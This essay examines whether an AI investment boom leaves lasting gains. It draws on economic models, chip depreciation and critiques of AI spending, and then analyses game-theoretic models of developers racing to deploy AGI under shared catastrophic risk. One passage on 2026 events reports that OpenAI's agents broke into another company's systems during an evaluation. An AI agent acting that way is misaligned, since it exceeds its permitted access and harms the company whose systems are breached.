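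A boom can start with a mistake. Suppose investors overestimate capital's annual return by x percentage points. They pay more for capital, so companies build more. As results disappoint, the error shrinks. After t years, x has fallen from its initial value x₀ to x₀/(1 + ht), where h is the initial speed of learning.

In Caballero's example, investors start by overestimating returns by 5 points, and h sets how fast they learn. If h is 0.05, they are still 3.3 points too optimistic after ten years, and the capital stock passes the threshold of 1.28 in time. Prices then settle at a level that the high-capital economy can support, and the capital stays. If h is 1, the error falls to 2.5 points after one year and below 0.5 after ten. Capital never reaches the threshold, prices crash, and the extra capital wears out until the stock is back at 1.15. If investors learn fast enough, no initial error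 within the model's limits is large enough to push capital past the threshold.

### Who gains and who pays

By the same formulas, moving from the low state to the high one raises the capital stock by a third, output by 11% and wages by 3.5%. Workers' share of income falls from 67% to 62%, but workers are better off in absolute terms. Even a failed boom doesn't push wages below their starting level.

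Capital owners fund the boom by consuming less while they build. They also earn less than they expected and bear the fall in prices. But if the boom succeeds, they end up with a larger capital stock, so Caballero does not conclude that they lose overall.

In the model, workers are protected partly by the assumption that they own no shares, have no pensions and never lose their jobs. Companies also add enough conventional capital alongside AI to keep wages from falling. A real crash could hurt workers in all the ways the model leaves out.

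All the investors in this model share one belief, so it represents collective optimism rather than disagreement. None of them pays a speculative premium, because none expects to resell to a more optimistic buyer. Disagreement might have a similar effect in a market without short selling, where optimists would set the price. If pessimists could bet against the boom, they might end it before the capital stock crossed the threshold.

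### What changed between January and July

In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Caballero described the boom as rational but fragile. This version had no bubble, in the sense of a price above fundamental value. Investors could coordinate on high prices, and the resulting growth would justify those prices as long as everyone stayed confident. If investors lost confidence for any reason, prices would fall, investment would collapse, and the weaker economy would justify the pessimism.

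In July, Caballero reversed the central result from January. Rational investors can no longer lift the economy out of the low state, and the boom happens only if investors overestimate returns. The boom now ends because evidence arrives, whereas in January a change of mood was enough to end it.

The treatment of consumption may explain the difference. In the January version, capital owners consumed according to a rule based on their wealth, including paper gains. In the July version, they consume whatever is left after investment, so a rise in share prices does not free resources by itself. The revised model gives weaker support for high AI valuations, because in it peak prices are too high even if the boom succeeds.

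### Prices that fall without anyone having made a mistake

Prices can also soar and collapse even when everybody reasons correctly. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) model a new technology whose productivity is unknown. Companies first try it on a small scale. If the results are good enough, the whole economy adopts it and cannot go back.

Good results raise the profits that investors expect. But as adoption becomes likely, a failure of the technology would hurt the whole economy, and investors can no longer spread that risk across other assets, so they demand a higher return. Suppose investors expect a share to pay 100 in ten years. At a required return of 5%, it is worth 61 today. If good news raises the expected payment to 130, the price climbs to 80. If the required return then rises to 10%, the price drops to 50, more than a third below its peak,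 even though the expected payment is still 130.

Investors in the model never expect this fall. It looks like a regular pattern afterwards because people study the technologies that succeeded.

Pástor and Veronesi test the model on American railroads and the internet. They date large-scale adoption of railroads to around 1857, when railroad shares fell further than others, and that of the internet to 2002. Between 1997 and 2002, the volatility of the Nasdaq index tripled and its sensitivity to the wider market doubled. US productivity growth then accelerated. These patterns fit the model, but they come from only two episodes, and ordinary over-optimism also predicts a boom followed by a crash.

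Uncertainty alone can also raise share prices. Suppose a share pays 1 next year, its payments grow at rate g, and investors require a 10% return. It is worth 1/(0.10 − g), or 20 at 5% growth. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth either 12.5 or 50, which averages 31. If growth then turns out to be 5%, the price falls by about a third, even though the average forecast was right. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) concludes from this that AI share prices should fall relative to earnings as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. The models cannot predict when that will happen or whether it will end badly.

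A slump in AI shares is therefore weak evidence that companies built too much. It is also weak evidence that they built the right amount, because Pástor and Veronesi assume that investors judge the technology correctly throughout.

### Whether disagreement pays for useful innovation

In this argument, disagreement about which company will win leads investors to fund more competitors. Suppose four start-ups each cost 40 to launch and compete for a market that is worth 100 to a single winner. Investors who think all four have equal chances will pay 25 for each, which is too little for all four to launch. If each start-up has its own group of backers who give it a 60% chance, each can sell for 60 and all four go ahead. Everyone can agree that the four cost 160 in total and will be worth 100, but each group expects the others to lose.

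In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (2022), Haddad, Ho and Loualiche build a theory on this kind of disagreement and test it with over a million US patents. They count an industry as in a bubble if its shares have at least doubled in two years, beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points, and gained more than 50% over five years. This gives 74 cases between 1962 and 2017, each covering one industry in one year.

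They found 15% more patents in a typical field of technology during bubbles. Investors also valued a company's innovations about 40% more highly, but the company's profits over the next five years were no better than usual. When a company innovated, its rivals' sales suffered as much as usual, yet their share prices hardly reacted. This is consistent with each company's owners thinking their own company will win. General enthusiasm for the industry would not explain it, because investors would still see that one company's success hurts another.

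So bubbles come with more innovation, but the companies don't earn enough from it to justify what investors pay. The benefits to everyone else would have to make up the difference. If each start-up in the example also produces research worth 50 to other people, it is worth launching at a cost of 40, whoever wins the market. In an earlier version of the paper, Haddad and colleagues (2020) note that a bubble could then correct a shortage of new companies. Their later formula for the best tax on new companies gives a rough test. An overvaluation of 40% needs no correction if each innovation brings other people net benefits worth 40% of its value to the innovator. If the innovation mostly takes customers from rivals, new companies should be taxed.

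Other evidence on the companies that booms create is mixed. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found in *Investment cycles and startup innovation* that start-ups that raise their first venture capital in hot markets are more likely to go bankrupt, but those that reach the stock market have more patents, and other inventors cite their patents more. Venture capitalists seem to take bigger risks when money is plentiful, rather than simply backing worse companies. ISEG, a Lisbon business school, writes in its summary of *Asset Bubbles and Product Market Competition* (2024) that companies entering during bubbles tend to be unproductive and lack sound business plans. Both findings can be true if booms produce a few very good companies and many bad ones.

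### Railroads, fiber and chips

People who expect an AI boom to leave something useful behind often point to railroads and fiber-optic cable. In 1846, at the height of Britain's railway mania, Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new routes. Companies left about a third of the lines authorized during the mania unbuilt, but they completed roughly 6,200 miles of those approved between 1844 and 1846, more than half the length of today's British network.

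In the five years after the United States deregulated telecommunications in 1996, the industry invested more than $500 billion, mostly borrowed, in fiber, switches and wireless networks. By common estimates, at least 85% of the fiber was still unused four years after the crash. The idle fiber deteriorated little, and later internet companies could use it cheaply.

Computing chips lose value too quickly to sit unused for that long. Storm (2025) writes in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* that servers and related equipment have a useful life of three to five years and lose 20–30% of their value each year, and warns that AI chips could be obsolete within two or three years. The table shows how much of its value an unused asset would keep, assuming that track and fiber lose 3% a year.

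| Asset | Loss per year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track or fiber | 3% | 86% | 74% |
| Capital in Caballero's example | 5% | 77% | 60% |
| AI servers | 25% | 24% | 6% |

This is a serious problem for applying Caballero's model to AI. The high steady state exists only if AI capital saves more in wages than it loses to wear. In the example, 100 units save 8.9 a year and lose 5.7. At a 20% rate of wear and the same price, they would lose 22.7, so they would have to save more than two and a half times as much in wages. Rapid progress might make that possible, but a lasting gain would then depend on how good AI becomes as well as how much gets built.

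Chips often become obsolete because newer ones do the same work for less money. If chips that cost 100 today can be matched for 30 in three years, society can then replace them and keep the same computing power for 30. But anyone who waited could buy that computing power at the same price, so the boom's lasting gain from chips is worth at most 30.

Other parts of the investment last longer. Buildings, grid connections and power plants remain useful after several generations of chips, although Storm reports that gas turbines ordered in late 2025 would not arrive until around 2030. Turbine manufacturers are expanding slowly because a new factory needs ten to thirty years of demand to pay for itself. Research results and trained models can also outlast the hardware that produced them.

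Wang and Chen infer from the history of electricity that productivity may rise only after companies have reorganized their work. If AI follows the same course, many of today's chips will have been scrapped before the largest gains arrive.

### Storm's case that the spending cannot pay off

Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues that the boom will not even pay off for its investors. He cites a JPMorgan estimate that the AI industry needs $650 billion of revenue a year to earn 10% on its investment through 2030. That is about five times what analysts expect Anthropic alone to earn in revenue in 2027. The consulting firm Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short.

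Storm miscalculates ChatGPT's subscription revenue. He takes 5% of its 800 million weekly users to be about 4 million paying subscribers, but the correct number is 40 million. At $20 a month, they would pay $9.6 billion a year, compared with his figure of just under $1 billion.

His argument about costs is also weaker than it looks. The price of processing a million *tokens*, the word fragments that language models work with, fell from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025. Over roughly the same period, a typical business query grew from about 220 tokens to 22,000. These figures imply the cost of a query doubled, from about 0.44 cents to 0.88 cents. A company can afford that if the longer answer is worth even slightly more to the customer.

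Storm also predicted that adding computing power would soon stop improving language models and that they would never work reliably. The advances of 2026 contradict the first prediction, but his warnings about price wars and short-lived chips don't depend on it.

Storm's strongest objection to the idea of a lasting gain is that AI is drawing investment away from manufacturing, the electricity grid and other infrastructure. He also expects specialized AI tools for science and industry to pay off without such large data centers. In Caballero's model, capital owners fund the boom by consuming less, and conventional investment grows alongside AI. If they fund it by canceling factories and power lines instead, the economy's total capital may hardly rise, and the boom could end without reaching the threshold.

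### When the capital itself may be dangerous

Caballero's model includes no harm from AI, so more AI capital can only make the economy more productive. But the computing power, models and knowledge that a boom leaves behind may also raise the chance of a disaster. As with the data center in the earlier example, even a small increase in that chance could outweigh the economic benefit. Two people could agree on every financial figure in this section and still disagree about whether the boom left the world better off.

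Because chips wear out in a few years, they leave a smaller economic legacy than railroads, but they also pose a smaller lasting danger. Trained models and published methods don't wear out, and they can run on later chips.

In Caballero's model, a boom succeeds because companies finish enough building before investors learn that returns are lower than they thought. If people would also learn how dangerous AI systems are from those same years of experience, companies may do that building before the evidence on safety is available.

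## The view that competition forces commitment even on developers who share the same fears

Investors' misjudgments can push a boom too far, but two developers who judge everything correctly and agree with each other can also make choices that both expect to leave them worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this as a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Each developer deploys a system it considers too dangerous because it fears that the other will deploy first. Acting early for this reason is called *pre-emption*.

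### How the cost of a catastrophe cancels out

Suppose the system is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability p. In that case, the developer that deployed it (the leader) collects the prize, except for a share S that goes to the other developer (the follower). With probability 1 − p it causes a disaster that costs each of them D, whoever deployed it. D is the *catastrophe cost*. The expected payoffs are

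Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

A developer that is sure its rival is about to deploy will want to go first if the leader's payoff is higher. Both payoffs contain the expected loss from a disaster, (1 − p)D, so it cancels out of the comparison and leaves (1 − 2S)pV > I. As long as the follower gets less than half the prize, the developer races if

V > I/((1 − 2S)p)

A developer without a rival would deploy only if the leader's payoff was above zero, so its break-even condition is

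V > (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p)

With I = 10, p = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 50, the race threshold is 12.5 and the break-even threshold is 25. If the prize is worth 20, a developer that deploys gets 16 − 10 − 10 = −4 on average, and one that is beaten to the prize gets −10. Each developer therefore prefers to deploy, although neither would lose anything if both waited. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

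A worse catastrophe widens this range. If D is 500, a developer without a rival would wait until the prize was worth 137.5, but the race threshold would stay at 12.5. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the destruction counts only against striking. In the AGI race, a developer that waits suffers the disaster anyway.

The probability of a disaster affects the race threshold, because a disaster also destroys the prize. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 20.

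The suicide region exists when the race threshold is below the break-even threshold. Multiplying both by p and rearranging gives

D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − p))

If the winner takes everything (S = 0), any catastrophe cost D above zero is enough to separate the two thresholds. If the follower gets a fifth of the prize, D has to be above about 17 in the example. The proof in Tan's paper gives a different condition, D > (pV(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − p), which must be a mistake because it contains the prize V and neither threshold does. When S is zero, it is the condition for one particular prize to fall below break-even. For a prize of 20 it requires D to be above 30, but the thresholds already differ at D = 20, where they are 12.5 and 17.5. The mistake doesn't affect Tan's main result.

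Racing also leaves developers less time to make the system safer. Suppose another year of research would cut the chance of a disaster from 20% to 10%. Deploying would then be worth 18 − 5 − 10 = 3, so a developer without a rival would wait. The *option value of waiting* is what a developer gains by delaying an irreversible decision until more is known, and a developer that expects a rival to deploy first gives it up.

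Deploying can be bad for the two developers together even above the leader's break-even point, because the leader ignores the follower's losses. Counting D twice, once for each developer, raises the threshold from 25 to 37.5, and counting everyone else's losses would raise it much further.

### Whether the rival will deploy anyway

The catastrophe cost cancels out only if the rival will deploy whenever the developer doesn't. If the rival might wait, the developer also has to consider what happens if it deploys alone and if neither deploys. The table shows the developer's expected payoffs for a prize of 20. If both try to deploy, each is equally likely to get there first, and only the winner pays the cost of deploying.

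| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0 | −10 |
| Developer deploys | −4 | −7 |

If the rival deploys with probability q, the developer expects −4 − 3q from deploying and −10q from waiting. Deploying is better only if q is above 4/7, or about 57%. This figure depends heavily on the catastrophe cost:

| Catastrophe cost | Race threshold | Break-even threshold | Chance of the rival deploying that justifies going first |
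|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 15 | Any |
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 | Above 57% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | Above 82% |
| 500 | 12.5 | 137.5 | Above 97% |

So a larger catastrophe deters a developer that has any real doubt about its rival. Tan's result that the size of the catastrophe, D, makes no difference holds only when the developer is certain about its rival.

Tan also assumes that joining the race doesn't make the system less safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute this, arguing that speed leaves less room for caution and that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. A small loss of safety is enough to change the decision. In the example with D = 50, suppose the rival is certain to deploy. If joining the race lowers the chance of a safe system by more than five percentage points, the developer does better to stay out.

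### When a larger danger makes restraint possible

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that have not yet decided whether to race. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by giving up some safety. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A, and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c.

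Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is smaller than c, they are in a *coordination game*, in which each wants to do what the other does.

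| | Cost of 10 | Cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 51 for that country, 19 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

With a cost of 25, a country that accelerates alone gets 51 instead of 60, so neither country has a reason to break an agreement it expects the other to keep. But if both are already accelerating, a country that slows down alone gets 19 instead of 35. The cost cancels out of the second comparison, as it does in Tan's model.

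The earlier example, with I = 10, p = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 50, can produce both kinds of game, depending on the size of the prize:

| Value of the prize | Best choice if the rival waits | Best choice if the rival deploys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | Wait | Wait | No race |
| 12.5 to 25 | Wait | Deploy | Coordination game |
| 25 to 37.5 | Deploy | Deploy | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 37.5 | Deploy | Deploy | Both expect to gain |

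The suicide region is therefore the range in which developers who trusted each other could keep an agreement to wait without enforcement. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race, whereas real developers are already racing and have to assume that their opponents will continue. Tan may be right about how rivals behave, but that doesn't follow from the danger they share.

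Money already spent can turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a developer has spent 8 of the 10 it needs to deploy a system worth 20. Deploying now is worth 16 − 10 − 2 = 4, so the developer will deploy even if its rival waits. Early contracts can make a later agreement to hold back harder to keep.

A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely a disaster must be for restraint to become stable. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the chance must exceed 50%. If it is nine times as bad, 10% is enough. In an example where a disaster is a loss of 50 and winning is a gain of 20, the figure is about 14% once the cost of deploying is included. Amodei and Elon Musk, who leads the developer xAI, have given estimates of 10% or more, while some other heads of AI companies say only that the chance isn't zero. The post concludes that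 an agreement should be possible given what these leaders themselves believe.

The post also points out that fear of losing the race doesn't change this figure, but does make trust harder. Suppose a rival's safe system would leave the follower 20 worse off, perhaps because the rival would use it to dominate. Being beaten is then worth −26, and a 27% chance that the rival will deploy is enough to justify going first, whereas without that fear the chance had to be above 57%.

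Restraint that works while AGI seems distant may break down as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive, with some income from ordinary AI products in the meantime. In the dilemma with a cost of 10, accelerating against a cautious rival is worth 6 more than matching its caution if AGI arrives. If each country sticks to one pace and the chance of arrival is 10% a round, restraint is stable only if cautious development earns about 0.7 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 6 more.

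RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion by adding one feature at a time to a prisoner's dilemma. New weapons and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry less stable, while a growing risk to everyone could make cooperation possible.

### What happens with more competitors

Most of these models have two players. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows for more and lets each firm divide its resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of a disaster but slows the firm down.

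They find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed. A simpler example shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its system causes a disaster equals the fraction of its budget that it spends on speed. Winning safely is worth 100 to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm 100. If each firm chooses the best split given what the others do, the results are as follows:

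| Number of firms | Budget spent on speed, and chance of a disaster | Expected result for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 |

When two firms compete, each has a good chance of winning and a strong interest in making the prize safe, but when ten compete, a careful firm will probably lose to a less careful one. The five firms would all be better off if none had started, but a firm that drops out alone expects a payoff of −29 instead of −14 because the others continue.

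Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find a critical market size, a number of firms above which reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but the firms still race for it. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm "may as well participate". The two developers in the earlier example choose −4 over −10 for the same reason.

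More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the industry is above the critical size. Below that size, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of the money on safety, but above it they make a disaster more likely. The investor enthusiasm behind a boom could therefore reduce the danger in an industry of two or three developers and increase it in a crowded one.

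One of their results contradicts Tan's assumption that a developer that holds back loses the prize to a rival. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, because they face a less threatening rival and can afford to spend more on safety.

### When firms wait for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a product now or test it privately and release it later. A release shows everyone whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one before it does more harm. The first firm to release keeps most of the market.

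For example, suppose both firms have the same technology, which is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In each of two periods, a safe product earns 100, which the firms share equally if they enter together. If only one firm releases early and the product is safe, that firm keeps 70% of the market in the second period. An unsafe release causes a loss, which the firms share if both release early. The table compares a case with perfect private tests and a loss of 110 to one with useless tests and a loss of 180.

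| | Perfect tests, loss of 110 | Useless tests, loss of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 25 each | 0 each |
| Both release early | 22.5 each | 5 each |
| Only one releases early | 30 for that firm, 15 for the other | −5 for that firm, 15 for the other |

With perfect tests, the firms would do best to wait, but each gains by releasing early, whatever the other does. With useless tests, they would do best to release early, but each would rather learn from the other's release than take the risk itself, so neither releases the product.

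In the full model, the effect of competition depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. When the risk is low, competition makes firms release too early. At higher risk it makes them release too late, and when the risk is very high they would wait with or without competition. A larger first-mover advantage or more similar technologies make a premature release more likely. In some cases there are two stable outcomes, one in which both firms wait and one in which both rush, and a firm rushes only because it fears missing out.

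These results apply to harms that a company can stop by withdrawing a product, such as bad medical advice or faulty code. If a rival's release caused an irreversible catastrophe, nobody could learn from it. When the harm can be stopped, a firm that waits also avoids the loss, which is an advantage that restraint lacks in Tan's model.

### Whether AI development is a race

All these arguments depend on how much a developer gains by being first. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026), writing mainly about the United States and China, argue that the gain is small and temporary. They see no finish line in AI comparable to the Moon landing in the space race, and a leader's discoveries soon reach its competitors. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach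 worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

If they are right, the follower's share in Tan's model is well above zero. At S = 0.4, the race threshold in the example rises to 62.5 and the break-even threshold to about 42, so neither developer would deploy at an expected loss. For a prize of 50, the leader would expect a payoff of 4 and the follower 6, so each would prefer the other to go first.

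The best counterargument is that AI could help build its own successors, which would let a small lead grow quickly. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of chips and electricity to limit this. Their argument looked stronger in May 2026 than it did by September, when Amodei thought that such self-improvement had begun, though it was not yet fully autonomous. He gave it as one of two reasons to slow down.

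Leaders may also race because they believe they are in a race. Each country's investment looks threatening to the other, which responds by investing more. In a coordination game, this is enough to start a race even if the prize is smaller than both sides think. One side may not be able to end the race just by changing how it talks, because it still has to convince the other.

### An experiment with human players

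Experiments can partly answer whether people respond to danger or to their rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a game in which 338 people recruited online played in pairs, each choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied.

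Every unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% for someone who played unsafe every time. A setback wiped out all the player's earnings, but only a player who won or tied could have one. The table shows the average earnings of players who make the same choice in every round, assuming the game lasts nine rounds, its expected length.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
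|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference, even though the higher risk cuts an unsafe player's earnings by three-quarters. They had also predicted that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices, and found no evidence for that either. They added the 10% version later.

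After these predictions failed, they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were 80–90% higher if the rival had just played unsafe. Copying is a sensible response to the payoffs. When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, a player who must choose one strategy for the whole game does best by matching the rival, so these versions resemble a coordination game.

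The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers excluded each player's first move. The pattern didn't hold among players who had just played unsafe. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without competition.

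More importantly, the risk was private. A player who stayed safe had no chance of a setback, whereas Tan's follower suffers the disaster in full. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people respond to their rivals' choices, but it doesn't test whether a shared catastrophe cancels out of their decisions. People might race more if caution couldn't protect them, or less if their own choices could hurt others.

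### How developers responded to danger in 2026

Tan predicts that a limited disaster won't slow the race, because the prize for winning will be as large as before. Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested this prediction. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. In September, Amodei cited the incident when he called on developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed and promised to give independent evaluators the same access to OpenAI's systems as employees. Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that their companies were still investing heavily in more capable systems. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that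 President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

On November 30, Anthropic went further and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition never lets a developer hold back. However, Tan's model is about deployment, not training. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which would make up some of the lost time. A company near the front can probably tolerate a six-week delay even if it expects its rivals to keep going. Amodei doesn't seem to think voluntary restraint will spread far, since he said only a law could ensure that most companies comply.

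## The view that each developer's trust in its own caution speeds the race

The two developers in the earlier example agree that either one's system would have a 0.8 probability of being safe. Real developers often think their own system would be safer than a rival's. That belief gives them another reason to go first, which gets stronger the worse a catastrophe would be.

### The gain from believing oneself safer

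Tan extends the race model to this case. Suppose a developer thinks its own system is safe with probability p_self and its rival's with probability p_rival. If the winner takes everything, the developer expects

Leader: p_self × V − (1 − p_self)D − I

Follower: −(1 − p_rival)D

The catastrophe cost D no longer cancels out. The gain from going first is

p_self × V − I + D(p_self − p_rival)

Tan calls the last term the savior premium. It is the loss the developer expects to prevent by deploying in place of a less careful rival. The developer races if

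V > [I − D(p_self − p_rival)]/p_self

With I = 10, p_self = 0.8, p_rival = 0.7 and D = 50, the premium is 5 and the race threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If D is 100, the threshold falls to zero, so the developer would pay 10 to deploy a system that earns nothing in order to keep its rival from deploying. Tan concludes that the developers who worry most about a catastrophe and about their rivals' carelessness have the strongest reason to hurry.

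Like Tan's baseline result, this assumes the rival is certain to deploy. The table shows how sure a developer has to be before going first makes sense when the prize is 20.

| Catastrophe cost | Race threshold if it trusts itself more | Required chance of the rival deploying, equal trust | Required chance if it trusts itself more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.25 | 57% | 42% |
| 100 | 0 | 82% | 64% |
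| 500 | Below 0 | 97% | 77% |

So a developer with real doubts about its rival still becomes more cautious as the catastrophe gets worse, but now only up to a limit. The figure in the last column never goes above 80%, however large D is, while the figure beside it approaches 100%. An agreement to wait also remains possible, because a developer that deploys alone still expects to lose 4 when D is 50.

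If both developers reason this way, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose each system is safe with probability 0.7, but each developer puts its own at 0.8. For a prize of 10, each thinks going first is better than following by 8 − 10 + 5 = 3, where 8 is the expected prize, 10 is the cost of deploying, and 5 is the premium. Going first is actually worse by 3, because the expected prize is only 7 and the premium does not exist.

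One of the two could still be right. Tan suggests that such beliefs may reflect real differences in how much developers invest in safety.

### Why developers say they compete

Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of three company heads. Amodei has argued that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Musk presented xAI as a correction to OpenAI and Google, whose systems he considered misaligned. Altman has defended OpenAI's approach by saying that AGI led by the democratic United States is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

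Tan treats all three as claims to superior safety, but only Musk's fits the savior premium closely. Altman's is mainly about who would control a system that works. A developer worried about control would hurry even if it thought every system equally safe, and a larger potential catastrophe wouldn't make it hurry more.

Amodei has given both kinds of reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company builds carefully, succeeds commercially, and so makes safety something that companies compete on. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that when many organizations can build powerful AI, the danger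 depends heavily on how they build it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei also wrote flatly in an earlier essay that others would go ahead regardless. A developer who is sure of that is in the position Tan describes.

Still, a race to the top differs somewhat from a race to deploy because it works through example, and a company can set an example from second place, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei now wants the industry to slow down, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model. Before the delay, though, its progress had been getting faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training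 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, so the figure provides little evidence about whether the company's beliefs caused it.

### When the most optimistic estimate decides

Developers can also go wrong together without any rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can carry out a project alone. Each makes an independent estimate of the project's value and acts if the estimate is positive. If each has a chance p of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is

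1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose releasing an AI system would be worth −1 to the world, and developers' estimates of that value are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has a 16% chance of thinking the release is a good idea.

| Developers able to release it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
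| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

This is the *unilateralist's curse*. Nobody in the example is selfish or biased, and if the five developers averaged their estimates, they would be wrong only about 1% of the time. But when any of them can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest of the five estimates, which is slightly above zero on average.

Tan uses the same name for the savior premium, although the two ideas differ. Bostrom and his co-authors assume that a project is equally valuable whoever carries it out, so the person who acts must think the project is good. Tan's developer may think deployment is a bad bet and still prefer its own system to a rival's.

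The two errors can combine. Suppose five developers are equally careful, and each would have a 70% chance of building a safe system. Each judges the others correctly but typically misjudges its own chance by about 10 percentage points. The most confident of the five will put its own chance at about 82% on average and see a savior premium where none exists.

### The remedy and its limits

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* as the remedy. Under this principle, people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the bias.

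They can do this by pooling their evidence, by discounting their own estimates, or by leaving the decision to the group. Someone who discounts asks what the project would be worth if everybody else had judged it less favorably, because the decision to act alone makes a difference only in that case. In one of the paper's examples, a person should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. Leaving the decision to the group requires less calculation. In the example with five developers, a majority vote would approve the harmful release about 3% of the time instead of 58%. Letting one person decide would also remove the bias if that person were chosen by a trait unrelated to optimism, such as being the tallest.

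American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. Attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February.

AI developers would find this harder. Pooling evidence could reveal the methods that make a system dangerous, and people who have seen the same evidence may still disagree. National laws leave the same problem between countries, since the most optimistic country can still act alone. A developer that expects its rivals to ignore a vote also has the reason Tan describes for going first.

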